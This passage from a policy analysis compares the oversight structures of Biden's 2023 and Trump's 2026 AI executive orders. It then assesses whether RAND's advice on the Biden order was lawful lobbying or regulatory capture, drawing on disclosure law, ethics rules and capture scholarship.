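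| | Biden's Section 4.2 (2023) | Trump's Section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Reports on training plans, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
| How a model qualifies | Training compute above a published threshold | A decision by the director of the National Security Agency, using classified tests |
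| Dangers that define a covered model | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | Not covered |
| Statute used to bind companies | Defense Production Act | None |

Both presidents singled out the most capable models, worried about how they could be used in a cyberattack, and wanted officials to know about them early. But Biden's order had companies test their own models and report the results, whereas Trump's invites government experts to test them. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the resemblance when it describes the new structure as closely mirroring Biden's.

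In that one respect, Trump came closer than Biden to the outside assessments that Jeff Alstott had recommended to the Senate in 2023. But Alstott also wanted a power to hold back unsafe models, and Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute.

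The 30 days in the order run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", which are organisations that get it early so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems. The government can therefore see a model before the banks and software companies that will test their defences against it. Several news reports described the 30 days as a period before the model's public release, which comes later.

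Biden's threshold for selecting models was public but crude. Trump's order uses a test of what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. But the test is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly. It is also narrow. In IST's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), a collection of comments from staff at a technology policy institute, Jennifer Tang noted that the order leaves open how the government will handle risks other than cyberattacks. The order does not mention biological weapons, the danger that RAND's researchers had stressed most.

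### Who shaped the 2026 order

The immediate cause of the order was Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because hackers could have used it against critical infrastructure. Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating a text. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the officials briefed the leading AI companies on it and that Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing. The signed order gives the decisive role to the National Security Agency, which must consult Commerce and other departments.

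Trump was due to sign on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start. Sacks had by then left his post as AI adviser for a seat on a presidential advisory council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly told him that voluntary review could turn into licensing, and that a later president could make the review compulsory. Critics had similar fears about the reporting duties Biden introduced. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build AI models, also called Trump, Kahn reported.

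Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft already explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, and that its testing provision resembled a "kick the tires" period that Frazier, a law scholar, had proposed with Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. As with Alstott's testimony in 2023, the resemblance does not prove that officials took the idea from Frazier and Ball. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test companies' models before release, so officials had a precedent for the provision within the government.

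Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles supported a voluntary system, TechCentral.ie reported. Less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony, senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a decision indefinitely. Officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and otherwise changed little of substance, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a copy of a WIRED report. Sacks then praised the order for expressly forbidding a new licensing system, NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported. The draft he had helped to stop contained the same prohibition. He may have cared more about the shorter review period, or he may have decided to support a policy he could no longer prevent.

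Neither Kahn nor Frazier and Rozenshtein mention RAND in their accounts of the negotiations. The outsiders they name are mostly company leaders, investors and political allies of Trump, including Steve Bannon, who signed a letter with more than 60 others asking for compulsory testing. The reporting on this intervention is more specific than anything published about RAND in 2023, and includes who called Trump, on what day, and what happened to the order as a result.

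Companies were involved again when officials worked out the details. At a White House meeting on 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a framework for the reviews, which the administration decided not to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models and that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed. Biden's critics had made a similar complaint about large companies' influence, but his rules were public. Trump's framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

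The administration has also used mandatory measures outside the framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), five senators asked which legal powers officials planned to use in future and whether independent experts could take part in testing models. Section 4.2 of Biden's order did not give the government power to withdraw a model from use.

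## Is it lawful and normal for a think tank to help write an executive order?

Any think tank may lawfully send draft text for an executive order to the White House, and officials may use it word for word. Groups close to both parties have tried to influence orders this way. It remains legally unsettled whether RAND should have reported its work as lobbying and whether Jason Matheny was free to contact his former White House colleagues about it. Influence alone would not amount to regulatory capture, and the public evidence does not meet the standard that scholars have proposed.

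### How outsiders can reach a draft

Kennedy's *Executive Order 11030* (Office of the Federal Register, 1962), which sets the procedure for preparing executive orders, gives outsiders no role but does not stop officials from consulting them. The official sponsoring an order sends a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB or the Justice Department can then object, but Richards explains that the draft can still go to the president with a statement of the reasons for the objection. Presidents seldom join the negotiations over wording.

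An outsider has the best chance of influencing the text before OMB circulates it, while the sponsor is still deciding what to include. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, says OMB then guides the sponsor through the agencies' comments and indicates which ones it can ignore. This favours whoever wrote the first version. Later, an outsider can persuade an agency to request a change during its review, or call someone senior, as David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did in 2026.

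An agency that writes a regulation must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down the regulation if it does not. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the law behind these duties, the Administrative Procedure Act, does not let courts review the president's own actions. Biden therefore had no duty to publish a draft of his order or invite comments on it. The Commerce Department published its 2024 proposal for permanent reporting rules, so critics of the compute thresholds could object on the record. People outside the government had that chance with Section 4.2 itself only if officials chose to consult them.

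The records behind an order also stay secret longer. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's immediate staff or the National Security Council. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, and he can keep some confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office. But the Freedom of Information Act covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Commerce Department, so anything RAND staff sent to either might come out sooner.

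### Other groups that have supplied text

In the best-documented case, a lobbyist at the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, emailed a suggested executive order in March 2001 to an Energy Department official working on Vice President Dick Cheney's energy plan. Two months later George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13211, which makes agencies explain how major regulations would affect energy supply. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the email through a lawsuit. The suggested order and the signed one had much the same structure, and one important passage was nearly identical. No comparable draft from RAND has become public.

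Think tanks have drafted many executive orders for an incoming president. Before the 2024 election, *The New York Times* reported that the America First Policy Institute, founded by former Trump officials, had drafted nearly 300 for a second Trump term. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 also included preparing orders for the first months of a new administration. A president can pick from such drafts without saying who wrote them.

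The liberal think tank Demos published proposals in December 2020 for federal agencies to help people register to vote. By the time Biden signed an order on the subject in March 2021, Demos's president and its director of legal strategies had taken jobs in his administration. As in RAND's case, the public evidence consists of matching proposals and close personal ties, with no draft that would prove who wrote what.

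Supplying ideas or text for an order is therefore ordinary in Washington. Unlike these groups, RAND has a reputation for neutrality. An official who reads a draft from the petroleum institute or the America First Policy Institute knows roughly what the group wants. Advice from RAND looks more like a technical opinion, so the official has less reason to ask who paid for it.

### Federal advisory committees

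The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get its collective advice. The group generally needs a charter, a balanced membership, open meetings and public records. The Act does not apply when an official asks one expert, or several experts separately, for an opinion.

The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), holding that it did not cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department regularly asked to assess possible judges. RAND is also a private organisation that the government did not set up to advise on the order, so its staff could almost certainly send suggestions without triggering these rules. The rules might have applied if White House officials had assembled RAND researchers, company employees and academics into a panel that met and agreed on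 recommendations, but nobody has reported such a panel.

### Lobbying disclosure

The lobbying law is a closer fit because it expressly covers executive orders. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act*, as reproduced by the U.S. Senate, defines a "lobbying contact" to include any spoken or written communication to a covered official about the "formulation, modification, or adoption" of an executive order. Everyone employed in the Executive Office of the President is a covered official. Whoever makes the contact must be acting for a client, but an organisation whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client.

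The Act has many exceptions. Alstott's testimony to the Senate was not a lobbying contact, because Congress exempted testimony to its committees. Another exception covers written answers to an official's request for "specific information". RAND said in 2025 that its researchers responded to requests from policymakers, which fits this exception well, though perhaps not completely. A written answer to an official who asked how many operations GPT-4 took to train would be exempt, but if the official asked RAND to draft the reporting requirement, the result is harder to describe as specific information. Advice over the telephone might not qualify either, because the exception is for written material.

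A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact that no exception covers and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months. For a full-time RAND employee, that is about 13 working days. Background research counts only if the person intended it for use in lobbying when they did it. A researcher who drew on a study written for publication and spent a week emailing officials would fall below the threshold, but one who spent most of September and October 2023 on the order could have exceeded it.

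According to Legis1, RAND has lobbied since 2002, mostly through its own staff, on defence bills and on money for federally funded research centres. It later hired an outside firm, Mercury Public Affairs, to lobby on homeland security research, and ended that contract in May 2026. Organisations with registered lobbyists must file quarterly reports naming the issues they lobbied on and the agencies they contacted, so RAND's reports for the second half of 2023 are the obvious place to look for any mention of the order. Its absence would prove a breach only if RAND's contacts and hours had met the Act's tests.

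PIABA (2025), an association of lawyers who represent investors, notes that in 2007 Congress raised the maximum fine for violating the Lobbying Disclosure Act to $200,000 and added a prison term of up to five years for knowing and corrupt violations. But the Act requires disclosure and does not ban lobbying, so if RAND did fail to report lobbying on the order, its advice would still have been lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* describes lobbying laws as an attempt to balance ordinary people's right to petition the government against the access that professionals enjoy.

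### Tax rules for charities

RAND is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so attempts to influence legislation may not make up a substantial part of its activities. For this purpose, "legislation" means action by Congress, state legislatures and similar bodies, or by voters in a referendum. It does not include executive orders, so RAND could have drafted all of Section 4.2 without using any of its lobbying allowance.

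Good Ventures, which provided most of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, faces stricter rules because it is a private foundation. It can owe a tax on money it spends on lobbying, but that tax also applies only to lobbying on legislation. Because a charity must serve the public, it would be a separate problem if RAND had written the text to enrich a particular company. Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust is a reason to ask whether this happened, but no evidence suggests that anyone at RAND wrote text for that purpose.

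### Federally funded research centres

RAND's four federally funded centres are subject to the strictest rules that apply to its research. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that such centres can get government data, including sensitive and proprietary information, that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, each must act objectively and independently, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency. A centre may also work for another agency if private firms cannot offer what it provides. At the Defense Department, the sponsor must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract.

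These rules cover only the four federal centres. The ban on using privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, for example, does not apply to the parent organisation. The technology and security centre that Alstott ran was not one of the four, and donors supported its work. If he and his colleagues advised the White House from there, using only donors' money and public information, the rules probably had little bearing on their advice.

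If the Department of Homeland Security instead asked its own centre at RAND for help, the advice was ordinary work for that centre, and any communication the contract required was exempt from lobbying disclosure. But the rule on conflicts of interest then applied directly, and the department should have known that RAND's president helped to oversee Anthropic. RAND has not identified the contract or fund that paid for the work, so it is impossible to say which of these descriptions is right.

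### Former White House officials

Federal criminal law permanently bars former officials from representing someone else on a matter they handled in office, but only if the matter involved specific parties, such as a contract or lawsuit. The ban doesn't cover a general policy on AI. The law also requires senior officials to wait a year after leaving before they contact their former office to influence it on someone else's behalf. Matheny had left the White House by July 2022, so that year ended several months before Biden signed the order.

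On his first day in office, Biden required his appointees to sign an ethics pledge that extended the one-year ban to two years and applied it to contact with senior White House staff. If the pledge covered Matheny, its ban ran until mid-2024, and a call to Ben Buchanan about the order in the summer of 2023 could have broken it, depending on the purpose of the call and on Buchanan's rank. The criminal statute exempts people who pass on purely scientific or technical information through approved procedures. That exemption might cover an explanation of training compute but probably not a recommendation to regulate it.

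If RAND's 2025 statement that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order is true, it would mean that he complied with the restrictions. They apply to the former official personally, so Matheny's colleagues could contact the White House unless they were under restrictions of their own. Alstott had held less senior posts there, and it is unclear whether the one-year ban covered him. An investigator would need the terms of both men's appointments, the dates they left and a list of their contacts in 2023 to check whether they complied. Cruz asked for a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees but not for either man's appointment papers.

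### Why officials accept the help

Political scientists have long noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them. Lobbyists would have little reason to do this if lobbying worked by persuasion or by buying votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites a finding that farm groups raised their donations by only $180 during debate on a 1985 farm bill, which seems too little to buy a vote. Think tanks have no campaign money to offer, yet congressional offices often call them for advice.

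Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists mainly give free labour to allied legislators. A legislator cares about many issues but has too little time and staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist who supplies research, political information or draft text lets the legislator do more on one of those issues. Neither has to change the other's mind, and the legislator feels helped rather than pressured.

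The form of the help affects what happens to the legislator's other work. The authors distinguish a simple gift of labour from a matching grant, where the lobbyist puts in more effort the more the legislator does. In their model, the price of progress on the lobbyist's issue is

p = 1 / (r × (1 + m))

where r is how much progress an hour of work produces and m is the hours the lobbyist adds for each hour the legislator spends. If m is 1, the price falls by half.

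Suppose an official has 40 hours to divide between AI reporting rules and AI bias, cares about both equally and makes the same progress per hour on each. Without help, the official spends 20 hours on each. If an outside expert hands over 20 hours of finished work on reporting, the official can spend 30 hours on bias and 10 on reporting, so both subjects get 30 hours of work. If the expert instead offers a matching grant, adding an hour of work for each hour the official spends on reporting, the result depends on how willing the official is to trade one goal for the other. An official who is quite willing (an elasticity of substitution of 2 in the model) cuts work on bias from 20 hours to about 13. An official who wants to keep the two in balance (an elasticity of 0.5) spends about 23 hours on bias, because the help on reporting frees some time.

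This gives a more exact version of the complaint that catastrophic risks crowded out present harms. RAND staff could have caused some crowding out just by making work on compute and biosecurity easier for officials, without arguing against any civil rights measure. RAND says its researchers answered requests, which resembles a matching grant because experts contribute more work as officials ask more questions. A complete draft would be closer to a simple gift, and could even have left officials more time to work on bias. The popular suspicion that a written draft is the worse kind of help may therefore be wrong, at least in terms of officials' time.

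Hall and Deardorff built their model for members of Congress. Hall and Miler (2021) extend it to legislators who challenge federal agencies, but neither study tests it on White House staff. Its main assumptions still fit those staff, who had more than 100 actions to prepare. Some of them, such as Buchanan, already believed that computing power mattered. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion mainly when an undecided legislator faces a close public vote, and an executive order involves no vote.

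Officials can also find such help hard to refuse because they know less than the people they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in technology are often the companies being regulated. A White House official who wanted advice on model security in 2023 could ask OpenAI, which had an obvious stake, or RAND. RAND looks like the more independent of the two, even with its funding from Open Philanthropy.

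That money still affects who can offer help. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz, in *Think Tanks in America* (2012), describes think tanks as organisations that have to satisfy donors, politicians, journalists and scholars at once. Hall and Deardorff see this kind of help as a threat to democratic equality, because only groups with money can subsidise their allies. A tenants' association with good ideas about screening software, for example, could not have lent the White House a team of researchers for the summer. This inequality can arise without any official behaving unethically.

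### What would count as capture

Some definitions of regulatory capture are so broad that RAND's work would almost certainly qualify. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes one of the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definitions, which includes any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, the American Civil Liberties Union and the labour groups that lobbied the White House might also have captured the order.

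Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, directs regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. They allow that unions or activists could also capture regulation, since such groups may, for example, value safety more than the public does. By the same reasoning, a donor worried about AI catastrophe could do so too.

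Their standard requires three kinds of evidence: an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, a policy shift away from that interest and toward the special interest, and intentional action by the special interest that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first requirement is difficult because people disagree about what AI policy is for. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the laws Congress has passed. The relevant law is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information for national defence. Reports on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons can serve that purpose, although critics thought it was a stretch to require continuing reports from commercial developers. A second approach is to compare costs and benefits. The reports cost developers little compared with what they spent on computing, but nobody has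 measured how much the reports improved safety.

To meet the second requirement, a critic would have to show what the order would have contained without RAND. Most of Section 4.2 had other likely sources, and RAND is most likely to have affected the reporting of computing clusters and the screening of DNA synthesis. It is hard to argue that either harmed the public. The public more plausibly lost something when the order left bias off the list of reportable tests, but no evidence connects that omission to RAND.

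The third requirement covers both action and intent, and the evidence for action is fairly good. RAND staff gave recommendations and probably draft text, and Open Philanthropy funded technology policy work at RAND partly to inform policymakers. The evidence for intent is much weaker. Carpenter and Moss require that the interest "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, and Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have sincerely believed that their priorities served everyone. But if sincerity were a complete defence, activists could hardly ever capture a policy, and Carpenter and Moss accept that they can. A fairer reading is that a donor has the necessary intent if it knows the public would choose differently and still tries to get its own way. Nothing public shows that Open Philanthropy thought about the order in those terms.

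Carpenter and Moss also warn against treating a revealing quotation as proof. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client to leave the new federal railway commission alone, because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what Olney expected. Critics have used Matheny's 2017 speech about the influence of junior officials and outside experts in a similar way.

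### The channels of influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, soon after Politico's story. Kevin Wei, the first author, was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, and the three other authors were at Harvard. A RAND committee approved the study's protocol. Because of these ties to RAND, the study is not the best source for judging RAND's own conduct, but its list of channels of influence is useful for examining the case.

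| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | Evidence in RAND's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Donors funded work on catastrophic risks, and Alstott's testimony concentrated on them |
| Advocacy | 13 | A RAND spokesperson confirmed "initial recommendations" |
| Academic capture | 10 | The gifts expanded teams that shared the donor's concerns |
| Information management | 9 | RAND's interim report on biological attacks lacked a comparison group, but there is no sign of deliberate withholding |
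| Influence through status | 7 | Officials had reason to trust RAND's name and technical knowledge |
| Media capture | 7 | None known |

The study also lists relationship networks, and Matheny's history with Buchanan is an obvious example. Several channels therefore fit, but the study counts influence as capture only if it also leads to a policy against the public interest. Because the study is about companies, applying its framework to RAND requires treating a philanthropic donor as an industry or showing that an AI company worked through the donor. A former congressional staffer interviewed for the study said that companies do not have to pay anyone to change their mind, because they can back people whose sincere beliefs already suit them. This describes Open Philanthropy's relationship with RAND well, except that the supporter was a foundation.

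Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured at that point, although many worried about industry's influence. They were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of rules that kept out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one said regulatory barriers to entry did not apply when training runs cost a billion dollars. Later research has been less reassuring about industry in general. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. It studied companies that develop and deploy large-scale AI, not think tanks or their donors.

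### The case for and against

The best argument for calling the episode capture is that money had already determined which experts were available when officials wanted help, which didn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Open Philanthropy's donors and staff had money, personal ties to Anthropic and unusually strong views about catastrophic risk. They gave discretionary funds to a president of RAND who shared those views and had recently left the White House. His researchers then supplied advice, and probably text, for the part of the order that imposed the strictest duties on private companies, through a process with no public comment. Those duties addressed the donor's main fears but not bias. Because the process was private, it is also unfair to demand that critics produce documents that only RAND and the government have.

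The objection to this argument is that it shows access and shared beliefs but not a loss to the public. Officials rejected or weakened most of what RAND staff publicly recommended, including the power to hold back dangerous models. The companies with ties to the donor got new duties and no known advantage. Many of the ideas came from elsewhere, and some officials held them before RAND received the money. Carpenter and Moss's definition also describes a repeated pattern, but this was one order that lasted less than fifteen months.

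The case against is stronger, because two of the three kinds of evidence that Carpenter and Moss require are largely missing. The secrecy is a good reason to investigate further, but it isn't proof of harm. "Donor-supported influence" describes what the public evidence shows, though the drafts could turn out to justify a harsher judgement.

Even that judgement would probably not justify Trump's revocation of the order. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no rule at all, or with a completely new one, and "weak" if the rule still does some good despite the special interest's influence. If RAND staff had successfully argued against testing for bias, Section 4.2 would most likely be a case of weak capture, and the natural remedy would have been to add bias testing to the reports.
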